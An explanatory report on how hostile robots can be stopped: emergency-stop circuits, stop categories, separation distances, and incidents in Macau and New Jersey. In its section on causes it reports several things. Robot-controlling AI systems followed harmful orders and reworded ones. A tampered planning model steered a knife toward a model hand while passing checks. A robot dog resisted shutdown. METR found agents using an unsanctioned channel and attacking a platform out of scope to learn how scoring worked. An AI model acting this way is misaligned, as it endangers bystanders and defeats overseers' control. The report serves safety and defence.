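# Countering dangerous robots: how they can be stopped, who may act, and who answers for the harm

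## Dangerous robots and the ways of stopping them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides by computer what to do and acts physically. Factory arms, humanoids, drones and driverless vehicles all fit this definition. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes them as cyber-physical systems, which means that a flaw or an intrusion in the digital part can make the physical part move. A hostile robot is one whose behaviour threatens people or property, whatever the cause, and the word does not imply that the machine intends harm. A delivery drone with a failing motor above a crowd is hostile in this sense, and so is a car that a thief controls remotely.

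For decades, the usual way to protect people from robots was to keep them apart. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how engineers could map the path of an industrial arm and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. Many newer robots run on foundation models, the broadly trained AI systems behind chatbots, and plan on the spot for rooms that no engineer has mapped. Their makers intend them for homes, hospitals and streets, where nobody can fence them off, so people nearby need a way to stop a robot that goes wrong.

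### Power, actuators, computer, communications

Every way of stopping a robot acts on at least one of four parts. All four are visible on the G1, a small humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells starting at $13,500.

The robot runs on a quick-release lithium battery that lasts about two hours. Anyone who can keep people away from it and wait that long can let it run down. Pulling the battery out is much faster but puts a hand within reach of the limbs.

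Actuators are the motors, brakes, grippers and propellers that turn power into motion. The *G1 Brochure* (2025) lists 23 joints and a maximum knee torque of 90 newton-metres for Unitree's humanoid robot. Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot* gives a higher figure from Unitree, 120 newton-metres for the strongest joint. At 90 newton-metres, the foot can push with roughly 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30 kg load, if the shin is about 0.3 metres long, which is half the brochure's combined length for calf and thigh. A swinging leg hits harder. Cutting power to the actuators stops them from driving the robot, but gravity and momentum can still move it, so a standing humanoid topples and a drone drops.

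The onboard computer reads the sensors (a depth camera and a laser scanner on the G1) and sends commands to the actuators. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes the stages of this process when a large language model directs the robot. A planner breaks a goal into steps, a translation module turns the steps into program calls or motor commands, and the hardware carries them out. Sensor readings then go back to the planner, which checks the result and corrects the next steps. A robot that can run this loop without outside instructions has onboard autonomy, and cutting off its radio may not stop it. Unless a separate check sits between the planner and the motors, the motors will carry out a harmful plan in the same way as a harmless one.

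The G1 communicates through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a handheld controller and over-the-air software updates. Operators can use such channels to stop a robot, but intruders can also gain access through them. If the link fails, the robot follows whatever lost-link behaviour its maker has programmed. A good one brings the robot to a safe state, such as parked, landed or powered off. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, spectators filmed a humanoid that lay on the ground and kept moving its legs after its remote control had stopped working, according to Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*.

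### Four causes of hostile behaviour

A robot can become dangerous because it has a fault, its operator misuses it, an outsider hijacks it, or the AI that controls it pursues something its users did not intend. The cause determines which controls people can still rely on to stop it.

When a robot has a fault, its operator still wants to prevent harm, and the official controls may still work. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a G1 that lost its balance at a show in China, fell and thrashed its limbs. It struck a man, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who shared the footage and says he works for a rival robot maker, Booster Robotics, blamed the training, saying the control software had learned to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. His diagnosis calls for some caution because he works for a competitor,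 but Futurism found the same flailing in some, but not all, other videos of falling G1s. If Chen is right, nothing in the robot was broken, and the software did what its training had rewarded.

The longest record of harm by robots comes from workplace accidents. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility for harm in autonomous systems, compiles 42 public records, including accident narratives from the US workplace-safety regulator for 1984 to 2024 and an analysis of 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In every incident with several failures, the harm required the combination of them, so one working safeguard could have prevented it.

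When someone misuses a robot, the official controls are in that person's hands. The best measurements of whether robots obey harmful orders come from a laboratory test by a group called RoboHarm. It gave AI-driven robot arms five orders that an ordinary person would refuse, among them stabbing a lifelike doll and pushing a screwdriver into a toaster. The group tried each order 20 times on each of three AI systems, for 300 trials in all. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused to stab the doll in one trial and stabbed it in the other 19. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 times, but it refused only once in 80 trials of the four less obvious dangers. The robots' clumsiness prevented much of the remaining harm, a protection that more dexterous robots would remove. With the toaster, Fable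 completed six of 20 attempts and Astra seven, and the rest failed in execution.

Barez and his colleagues found a related weakness in several AI-controlled robots, which rejected openly violent orders but carried out hazardous ones after the researchers reworded them. Barez calls this "going rogue", but it belongs under misuse because a person supplied the harmful purpose each time.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes over a robot from a legitimate operator, who may not notice. Researchers demonstrated one form at a robotics conference in October 2026, after tampering with the language model that planned a mobile robot's tasks. When told to slice an apple, the robot moved a plastic knife towards a plastic model of a human hand, according to Channel 24's *Инженеры смогли обмануть робота так, чтобы тот отрезал пальцы пользователя*. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports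 that the attack succeeded in nearly all tests across several robot models and that the main software looked normal in security checks. The researchers staged the demonstration on a robot they controlled, so it shows that the attack works but gives little indication of how often criminals could succeed. The normal appearance is the main worry for anyone responding, because an operator who inspects the robot and finds nothing wrong may put it back to work.

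The remaining cause is rogue AI, an AI system acting outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend. No robot attack on a person in the news coverage and research literature up to October 2026 is known to have had this cause, though a limited search could miss one. The closest case in public discussion occurred in Shaoxing, China, on 7 September 2026, when a humanoid robot kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand. Some viewers called it an attack. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) points out that the footage does not demonstrate any intention of the machine's own. The robot was supposed to imitate human movements and appeared to malfunction, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). In *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026),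 the Russian state outlet RT reports that the developers attributed the incident to faulty feedback in the control system or a miscalibrated motion sensor. The evidence points to a fault, but a video cannot confirm this without the robot's internal records.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports laboratory tests in which an AI-controlled robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

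Software agents acted outside their authorised scope in July 2026, though no robot took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel. It also found that about 700 joined an attack on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face despite recognising that it was out of scope. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automated scoring worked.

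### Responses, from mildest to most drastic

The mildest response to a dangerous robot is to use the stop its maker built in. An emergency stop halts dangerous motion and overrides all other commands. Some robots also enter a safe state on their own when a sensor or motor fails. Barez argues for protections that do not depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A stop that runs through the same software as the misbehaving controller gives much less assurance that the robot will halt.

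An operator, a maker or an authority may intervene remotely by sending a command to halt the robot or steer it to a safer place. Remote disable is the ability to stop a robot over a network. Jamming, which blocks a radio or navigation signal with interference, is a cruder method because the person using it cannot control what the robot does next and must rely on its lost-link behaviour. It may have no effect on a robot with enough onboard autonomy. After a hijacking, the attacker may also control the channel needed by anyone trying to stop the robot.

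Physically disabling a robot does not depend on its software. Methods range from blocking the robot's path or catching it in a net to destroying its motors or power supply. They can cause damage, send parts falling or flying, and endanger anyone who has to come close.

Militaries can use weapons and sensors that police forces seldom have. Much of the relevant equipment is for counter-drone measures, which detect, track, divert, seize or destroy unmanned aircraft. It includes directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a laser beam or microwaves.

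The most drastic response is a fleet-wide shutdown. A fleet is a group of robots that share software or a control service, and can therefore fail, be hijacked or be stopped together. Shutting down a fleet need not damage any robot, but it is drastic because it also stops every robot that was working properly, including those that people depend on at that moment.

These responses are in order of preference, but nobody has to try each one in turn. A guard with two seconds to act may have only a physical option.

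### Three example machines

The right response depends greatly on the robot, as three examples show: a 35 kg humanoid in a shopping centre, with roughly the build of Unitree's G1; a 2,000 kg driverless car in city traffic; and a 10 kg drone approaching a full stadium. The kinetic energy of each is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. In the table, the humanoid's speed is close to what Unitree states for the G1, and the other speeds are assumptions for illustration.

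| Machine | Speed | Energy of motion | If the actuators lose power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 35 kg | 2 m/s | 70 joules | It falls over |
| Driverless car, 2,000 kg | 50 km/h | about 190,000 joules | It rolls on until brakes or an obstacle stop it |
| Drone, 10 kg | 20 m/s | 2,000 joules | It falls to the ground |

The car carries more than 2,500 times the humanoid's kinetic energy, far too much for a bystander to stop it by standing in its way. For the drone, height matters more than speed. At 100 metres, its altitude gives it about 9,800 joules of additional energy, and much of that reaches whatever it lands on, after losses to air resistance. Even the humanoid can do harm, since toppling it releases roughly 200 joules, about three times the energy of its walk. These figures leave out what its limbs can do and what it may be holding.

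Humanoids can exceed 35 kg. In October 2026 Unitree presented the H2-X, a humanoid meant for security and rescue work, and released a video of it kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. But the robot lost part of a leg in a failed flip at a demonstration the next day, as Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports.

### What limits the choice

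Many ways of stopping a robot take too long to prevent harm. In Shaoxing, the robot kicked a few seconds after the engineer started its program, and knocked the device out of his hand. A driverless car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. Someone has to notice the danger, decide what to do and reach whatever they need to do it. A remote stop that requires calling the manufacturer first is useless if the collision happens before then.

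A response that stops a robot can still be the wrong one if it endangers bystanders. The man with the bleeding nose was hurt while trying to catch a falling robot. In the shopping centre, cutting the humanoid's power is reasonable once people have moved out of the area where it could fall. The car may need to leave its lane before it stops, because a stationary car in moving traffic is a new hazard. The drone can't stay in place without power, so it needs somewhere to land or, as Vermeer and colleagues note, somewhere to crash without killing anyone. A forced landing may be acceptable over the car park, but over the stands it could cause the injuries it was meant to prevent.

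Being able to stop a robot does not give someone the legal right to do so. Force generally has to be necessary and proportionate to the threat. Whether it is lawful also depends on who acts and by what means. Pressing a marked stop button on the humanoid raises few legal questions, whereas taking over the car's controls or shooting down the drone interferes with someone else's property and can endanger third parties. A stadium steward may see the drone first but have no right to interfere with it. If the agency with that right learns of the drone only when it is over the stands, the drone has already passed the safest place to bring it down.

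## Judging the threat and the time available

The first person to deal with a hostile robot is often a guard, a police officer or a passer-by with no access to its controls. Five questions help that person decide what to do:

1. What can the machine do?
2. Who is within its reach?
3. Is it carrying anything?
4. What is directing it?
5. Will it stop if left alone?

The order starts with what a person can see. A glance usually shows how large and fast a machine is, who is near it and whether it is holding something, which is enough to decide whether to move people away. It takes longer to find out who or what is controlling the machine. *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers many of the same points for drones. It also advises site owners to learn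 in advance which flights are routine in their area, such as deliveries, hobby clubs and pipeline inspections, because most drones near sensitive sites are probably harmless.

### Energy, reach and payload

Kinetic energy gives a first estimate of how hard a machine can hit. The humanoid has 70 joules at walking pace, while the car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has ½ × 2,000 × 15² = 225,000 joules. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a car has about 17% more energy at 54 km/h than at 50 km/h. To reach these speeds by falling, the humanoid would have to drop about 20 cm and the car 11.5 metres.

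How far a robot can reach depends on its speed as well as its size. A humanoid 5 metres away arrives in 2.5 seconds at 2 m/s, and the car covers 60 metres in 4 seconds. Even a robot standing still can fall on someone. Unitree gives the G1's height as about 130 cm, so people need to stand at least that far from one that may topple, and further if it is swinging its limbs.

Energy alone understates the danger of a grip or a blade. A robot hand that closes with a force of 100 newtons over 2 cm does only 2 joules of work, but its motor can then hold that force on a trapped finger for as long as it has power. A blade is dangerous because it concentrates force. A push of 50 newtons from a flat palm of 50 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 10 kilopascals, while the same push through 2 square millimetres of knife edge exerts 25 megapascals, 2,500 times as much. A slow robot with a knife can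 injure someone badly with less energy than a harmless shove.

A drone's payload can matter more than anything else about it. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, roughly 2,000 times the kinetic energy of the 10 kg drone at 20 m/s, and a chemical sprayer can hurt people without the drone hitting them. CISA's *Recognize Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2025), a poster for security staff, lists loose wires, extra batteries and heavy taping among the warning signs. An amateur's repair can look much the same, so these signs justify keeping people back but do not prove there is a bomb. CISA advises staff to clear the area after a crash and leave the drone alone until a bomb squad or other authority has checked it.

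### What is directing it

Official guidance on suspicious drones mostly describes misuse. The signs given here of a fault, a hijacking or a rogue AI are inferred from how robots work and from known incidents, so they are less reliable than a tested checklist would be.

Aimless or repetitive movement suggests a fault, especially if it starts when the robot falls or receives a new command and is unrelated to where people are. Onlookers can mistake contact with a person for an attack, as they did in Shaoxing. They can also mistake smooth movement for a deliberate approach, since a drone with a bad position reading may fly steadily towards a crowd.

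CISA lists signs of misuse in both a drone's flight and its operator's behavior. The drone may follow a perimeter line or keep appearing when hazardous materials arrive. The operator may work from a hiding place, run away when approached or try to destroy the equipment. Many of the flight signs have innocent explanations. A drone inspecting a pipeline also follows a line, and flying at night is generally legal in the United States. Remote ID is a broadcast that identifies a drone and its location. If the signal is missing, someone may have tampered with the transmitter, or the object may not be a drone. A person holding a controller beside a dangerous ground robot may be trying to stop it.

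A hijacking is more likely if the robot seems to move with purpose and its legitimate operator reports that it is following commands the operator did not give. Similar behaviour in several robots of the same make strengthens the suspicion, although a bad software update could also cause it. Loss of control is weak evidence by itself because a broken radio link has the same effect. The tampering demonstration of October 2026 showed that a clean software check does not rule out hijacking. It is even harder to determine who is responsible for an attack by many machines.

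Rogue AI is the hardest cause to recognise from outside. The clearest sign would be that the robot pursues a coherent task nobody gave it and works around attempts to stop it. A humanlike gesture or a threatening sentence is poor evidence, since a remote operator may be controlling the robot, and a language model can produce a threat unrelated to what the motors are doing. Confirming the cause would take the robot's records of its instructions and plans, which a responder is unlikely to have.

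If the operator is present, the most useful question in the first seconds is whether they can stop the robot now. If they can't, the responder should keep people away and assume that other commands over the same link may fail too.

Leaving the machine alone is sometimes the best choice, provided it will stop before it reaches anyone. *Understanding Your Authority*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for police, notes that a drone's battery typically lasts 20 to 30 minutes. Police can wait that long for a drone hovering over an empty field. But a drone flying at 20 m/s could cover 24 to 36 km in that time, so waiting would not protect a stadium 1 km away.

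### How waiting for permission removes options

The time available is the machine's distance from the people at risk divided by its speed. If guards detect a drone 1,000 metres from a stadium and it flies straight in at 20 m/s, they have 50 seconds. If they take 15 seconds to identify it, the drone will be 700 metres away and they will have 35 seconds left to get permission and act.

A response that takes *a* seconds can succeed only if permission arrives within 35 − *a* seconds. The action times in the table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

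| Response | Time to carry it out | Longest affordable wait for permission |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the drone's controls and steer it away | 25 s | 10 s |
| Jam its radio link and rely on its lost-link behaviour | 15 s | 20 s |
| Bring it down by physical means | 5 s | 30 s |

A 15-second wait rules out steering the drone to a safe place, and a 25-second wait leaves only the physical option. There is less time for that option than the table suggests, because a drone that loses power keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height of 100 metres, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, travels 90 metres forward. To land short of the stands, it must lose power at least 90 metres away from them, which cuts the longest wait from 30 seconds to about 25. Delay therefore removes the more controlled responses first and leaves one that drops the drone closer to the crowd.

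Earlier detection helps, since each additional 500 metres of detection range adds 25 seconds at this speed. Agreeing on permission before the event also helps. While they wait, staff can take steps that need no special authority, such as calling the drone's operator or moving people under cover. With the car or the humanoid, there may be no time to ask anyone. A pedestrian 60 metres in front of the car has 4 seconds to get out of its path.

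### The waiting robot in Macau

On 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies stopped in a narrow pedestrian lane in Macau to check her phone. When she turned round, a humanoid robot was standing behind her with its lights on. Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reports that she felt unwell and went to hospital, although the robot had not touched her. Dawn's *Macau woman hospitalised after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) reports that video showed her shouting at the robot while it waved its arms.

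The robot, a Unitree G1, belonged to an education centre, and a man in his fifties was testing it for promotional work. A representative of the centre said the robot had been leaving the area and had to wait behind the woman until she cleared the way, according to NDTV's *Robot "Arrested" In Macau For Frightening 70-Year-Old Woman*. The centre had a stake in this explanation, but it fits the police finding that there was no contact. Officers led the robot away, returned it to the operator and told him to be more careful.

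Her alarm was understandable, because a machine weighing about 35 kg was within arm's reach and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it signalled why it had stopped. The centre said staff were supervising a mixture of programmed movement and remote control, but she could not tell which was making the arms wave. If the centre's account is right, stepping aside would have ended the encounter. A spoken request to pass or a clearly visible attendant might have prevented it.

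### The New Jersey drone sightings

Reports of unidentified drones near sensitive sites in New Jersey began on 18 November 2024. The FBI opened an investigation two days later and set up a tip line on 3 December. By 14 December the FBI had received about 5,000 tips, fewer than 100 of which produced leads worth pursuing, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024). When investigators laid the reports over a map of air traffic, the densest clusters matched the approach paths to Newark, JFK and LaGuardia airports.

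Four federal agencies issued a joint assessment on 16 December, which AAAE's *Four Federal Agencies Released Statement About Their Ongoing Response* (2024) reproduces in full. They found no risk to national security or public safety in the civilian airspace, and concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars.

Much of the confusion came from how aircraft look at night. An aircraft flying straight towards an observer hardly moves against the sky, so its lights seem to hover. Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes government slides that trace several reports to this effect. Airliners bound for JFK, for example, seemed to hover over the ocean as they made an S-shaped turn. In another case, a "drone" spraying grey mist was probably a small propeller plane with condensation trailing from its wingtips.

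Expecting dangerous drones may have made the errors more likely. The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down New Jersey Drones* includes police emails from 19 November instructing officers to treat the drones as possibly carrying explosives. Officers then filed many reports, so police as well as nervous residents made mistakes.

The most serious consequence came on 26 November, when a medical helicopter was flying to collect a man injured in a car crash. At about 6:39 pm, firefighters saw what they took to be three drones near the landing site. Four minutes later, as the helicopter approached, they reported several more, and it diverted to another site. The government slides attribute the sighting to three aircraft lined up for a nearby airfield. That probably explains the first three lights, but it does not obviously explain the others in the police log. Nobody on the ground had established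 what the lights were in those four minutes, which is nearly five times the total time available at the stadium.

Some sightings had better support. Trained security staff saw drones over two military sites, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle, and by mid-December the authorities had found neither the operators nor the launch points. In January 2025 the White House said that the drones flying "in large numbers" had FAA authorisation for research and other purposes, and that many belonged to hobbyists (Bloomberg Government, *White House Says There’s No Problem With Drones Over New Jersey*, 2025). This account gives real drones a much larger role than the December findings did. The aircraft explanation is stronger for the individual cases in the slides, because investigators matched those sightings to flight records.

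### False alarms and missed threats

A responder can calculate how sure to be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the harm if nobody responds to a real threat, and *C* the loss from responding to a harmless machine. If the response would work, responding is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

How probable a threat must be to justify a response depends heavily on the response. Asking people to step back from a humanoid is a small inconvenience. If the possible injury is 1,000 times worse, a probability of 0.1% is enough to justify the request. Shooting at a light in the sky requires a higher probability because the light may be a crewed helicopter. If shooting by mistake would do as much harm as the suspected drone, the threshold is 50%, or higher if the shot might fail to stop the drone.

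By this reasoning, diverting the medical helicopter was sensible even if the lights were ordinary aircraft. A collision could have killed everyone on board. The diversion delayed treatment for a badly injured man, which could have harmed him, but the crew had another landing site nearby. Members of the public who pointed lasers or fired guns at supposed drones had no such justification. On 18 December, the FBI and state police had to ask people to stop, as the scare itself had become a danger to air traffic.

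The FAA also temporarily banned drone flights in 22 areas of New Jersey and 30 in New York, according to WHYY's *Mystery drone sightings continue in New Jersey and across the U.S*. These bans affected lawful pilots too. Fewer than 2% of tips produced even a lead, so a public report alone was a poor reason to use force, though it did justify a closer look.

Ignoring reports would be a mistake too, particularly near airports, where a single collision could kill hundreds of people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a reported drone collision near JFK in the summer of 2026, days after an airliner's crew reported a near miss on the way into Newark. It also says the FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month. For sightings that remain unclear, CISA recommends recording the details, sharing them within the organisation and watching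 for a pattern. That suits a drone loitering outside a fence, but there is no time to wait for a second sighting when a drone is flying straight at a full stadium.

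## Stopping a robot with its own safety controls

A responder needs much less evidence to justify pressing a robot's stop button than to justify shooting the robot. Whether the button works depends on the parts that connect it to the motors.

### From the button to the motors

On a typical industrial robot, an emergency stop takes five steps:

1. A person hits a large red button. It latches down and forces two sets of electrical contacts apart.
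2. Each set belongs to its own loop of wire, and the robot can move only while current flows in both loops. Opening the contacts interrupts the current.
3. A safety relay, a switching device separate from the robot's main computer, responds to the loss of current. It disconnects the motors at once or allows a short phase of controlled braking first.
4. Brakes clamp the joints. Springs push them shut and electricity holds them open, so they close when the power goes.
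5. The robot stays still until someone releases the button and gives a separate command to start.

A loose plug or a severed cable also interrupts the current and stops the robot. The second loop guards against a contact that sticks and lets current keep flowing after someone presses the button. If each loop had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking and the two failed independently, both would stick one time in a million. Water in the button's housing could affect both at once, so the real risk is higher. The safety manual Omron provides for Techman robot arms prescribes a controlled stop when the signals at the emergency-stop input don't match, and an immediate power cut for other faults. It also requires users to check that no hazard remains before they release the button.

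A wireless stop replaces the wire with a radio signal. In a good design, the transmitter repeats a "safe to run" message many times a second, and the receiver on the robot opens the safety circuit when a stop message arrives or the "safe to run" messages cease. If the transmitter sent a message only when someone pressed the button, a flat battery could leave it useless without anyone knowing. The drawback of relying on repeated messages is that the robot sometimes stops unnecessarily where reception is poor.

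A robot's stop controls should not depend on its main computer. A software crash or a hijacker can block a stop control that is only an icon in an app, and language models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests. A relay that cuts power to the motors works the same way whatever the model is computing, provided the software cannot switch the power back on.

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 requires that people be able to see and reach an emergency stop quickly, that it work in every operating mode, and that releasing it not restart the machine (European Union, 2026, consolidated text). Faults in the control system's hardware or logic must not create hazards, though the maker can choose the circuit. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other protection, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button first.

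### Stop categories and what happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators immediately. According to one robot maker's glossary on ManualsLib, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the power on so the machine can brake under control, then cuts it. That maker's robots cut the power after one second or once the robot stands still. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards.

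Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a mill that holds sheet metal under high tension. A category 1 stop releases the tension gradually, whereas cutting the power could leave the sheet taut and at risk of breaking. The article recommends category 0 for a fire. It says category 2 may not be used as an emergency stop, because the motors stay live and another fault could start them moving. ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot* covers an industrial arm whose emergency stop installers can set to category 0 or 1.

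The standard is about machinery, so the table applies its categories to a humanoid, a driverless car and a drone only by analogy.

| Category | Humanoid | Driverless car | Drone in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: power off at once | Falls over | Rolls on unless its brakes engage by themselves | Drops |
| 1: controlled stop, then power off | Kneels, then goes limp | Brakes, ideally at the roadside, then switches off | Lands, then stops its propellers |
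| 2: controlled stop, power stays on | Stands and keeps its balance | Waits, ready to drive | Hovers |

A standing humanoid should normally kneel or sit before it loses power. But kneeling requires balance software, which may be what has gone wrong. The safety circuit can therefore give the robot two seconds to get down, then cut the power whether or not it has. If a humanoid is already thrashing on the floor, like the one that bloodied a man's nose in China, an immediate cut is better because the robot has no further to fall.

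The car needs brakes that work without its main power supply. Without them, it would roll about 560 metres from a speed of 15 m/s, assuming that tyre and air resistance slow it by 0.2 m/s². A drone with several propellers has no comparable brake. Landing from 100 metres at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds, and its propellers and flight controller must keep working throughout.

A robot can still hold energy after it loses power. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the parts that can store it, and warns that an arm can drop on a worker if a hydraulic line leaks. OSHA considers electric robots faster and safer to stop than hydraulic or pneumatic ones. Brakes can also cause harm by locking a robot's hand around someone's finger. European Union rules allow an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include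 opening the hand.

### Stops that need nobody to press a button

A watchdog timer stops a robot whose software has frozen. The program has to reset the timer at short intervals, and if it doesn't, the timer runs out and triggers a stop. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, a humanoid walking at 2 m/s travels 20 cm before the timer reacts, and a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres. But a watchdog detects only missed resets, and a program that has been hijacked or is carrying out a harmful plan can keep resetting the timer on schedule.

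An enabling switch lets a robot move only while the operator holds it. The usual type has three positions and allows movement only in the middle one. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. Technicians use these switches when they have to work close to an industrial arm. Guidance from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance association, describes a manual high-speed mode that lapses if the technician leaves the switch unpressed for more than five minutes, though DGUV does not count that timer as a safety function. In Shaoxing, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand. If the remote had had an enabling switch, the robot should have stopped at that moment, though the switch could not have prevented the first kick.

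The EU regulation also limits how makers can set a machine to behave when it loses its control link. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a stop signal arrives, if a safety-related part develops a fault or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The last condition should prevent cases like the one in Beijing, where a humanoid kept moving its legs after its remote control had stopped working. Remote disable cannot replace an automatic stop because it depends on a working link.

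A drone in flight or a car on a motorway cannot safely stop at once, so it must be able to land or reach the hard shoulder without outside instructions.

### How much room a stop needs

A protective stop starts when a sensor detects a person, so nobody has to press anything. The sensor has to detect people far enough away for the machine to stop before they reach it. ISO 13855, an international standard on the positioning of such sensors, calculates the minimum separation in its long-established form as

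*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, *T* is the total time for the sensor to respond and the machine to stop, and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the detection point before the sensor reacts. The standard usually uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. With a total time of 0.5 seconds and an allowance of 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm, the distance is 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres. If worn brakes lengthened the stop by one second, the distance would rise to 3.25 metres. A maintenance fault can therefore make a correctly placed sensor unsafe without any change that a passer-by could see.

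The formula is for a machine that stays in one place. If a humanoid is walking towards the person at 2 m/s, the distance it travels before stopping must be added. Suppose the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot then slows evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds. It covers 0.2 metres before braking and 0.4 metres during it, which brings the required separation to 2.25 metres. If it then toppled forwards, its height of 1.3 metres would raise that to about 3.6 metres. Nobody can keep that distance in a busy shopping centre, so a robot there has to move more slowly or have limbs too weak to injure people.

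For the driverless car, the stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At a speed *v* of 15 m/s, with a delay *t* of 0.5 seconds and braking *a* of 6 m/s², this comes to 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 60 metres ahead, the stop command has to come within 2.25 seconds. Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

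| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 26 m |
| Delay of 2 s, as when a remote operator has to react | 49 m |
| Slippery road, braking at 3 m/s² | 45 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 90 m |

A late stop is still worth making. If the command came when the pedestrian was 20 metres away, the car would hit them at about 8.7 m/s instead of 15 m/s, with a third of the energy.

### Where a failing robot should go

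Someone must decide in advance where a malfunctioning robot should stop if it can still move under control. Vermeer and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, propose a mandatory safe-shutdown mode in which the robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe area to wait for repair. A malfunctioning drone approaching a stadium would first avoid the stands, then any nearby electricity substation, and then land on an empty practice pitch if it could reach one.

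The safe area depends on the machine. RAND's examples are a designated corner of a room, the side of a road and a landing area. A robot that wanders into a crowded square could stand still until its path is clear, but a humanoid would have to keep its power on to balance. The place also has to be safe for people who may need to get past. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* tells operators to make sure that mobile robots do not stop in front of emergency exits, fire alarms or extinguishers.

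A strict ranking that puts people first can give bad results when the risks are uncertain. Suppose a drone can come down either in a field, where it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a walker, or in an unoccupied substation that supplies a hospital. Under the ranking, the drone would land in the substation, and the power cut might kill more people than the landing in the field would. Designers would do better to count the people who depend on infrastructure as people at risk.

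The ranking also relies on sensors and navigation that may have failed. A drone that has lost its position cannot find the practice pitch, and a car whose cameras have failed cannot tell an empty hard shoulder from an occupied one. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots might use a radio receiver to get the locations where they can safely shut down. That would help a robot that can still determine its own position, but it would need to verify the sender, or a hijacker could use the same channel to send the robot somewhere else.

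### Rules for machines that balance or drive themselves

Standards bodies wrote their robot rules mostly for machines that stay upright without power. According to a project notice from BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

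ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots on legs or balancing wheels. According to ISO, the international standards organisation, it was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026, so its requirements can still change. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said in a talk reported by ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. She said it has to address new hazards, including falls after a loss of power. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

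Once finished, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply to a humanoid in a shopping centre. It also leaves out road vehicles, aircraft and robots whose travel an operator controls entirely. For other settings, ISO refers to standards such as ISO 13482.

Unlike a voluntary standard, the EU's Machinery Regulation has legal force. It replaces the previous directive on 20 January 2027, according to AiPlusInfo's *introduction to robot safety standards*. Autonomous mobile machinery will have to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. If the machinery's behaviour develops through learning, its control system must still keep it within its defined task and movement space. Road cars have separate approval rules.

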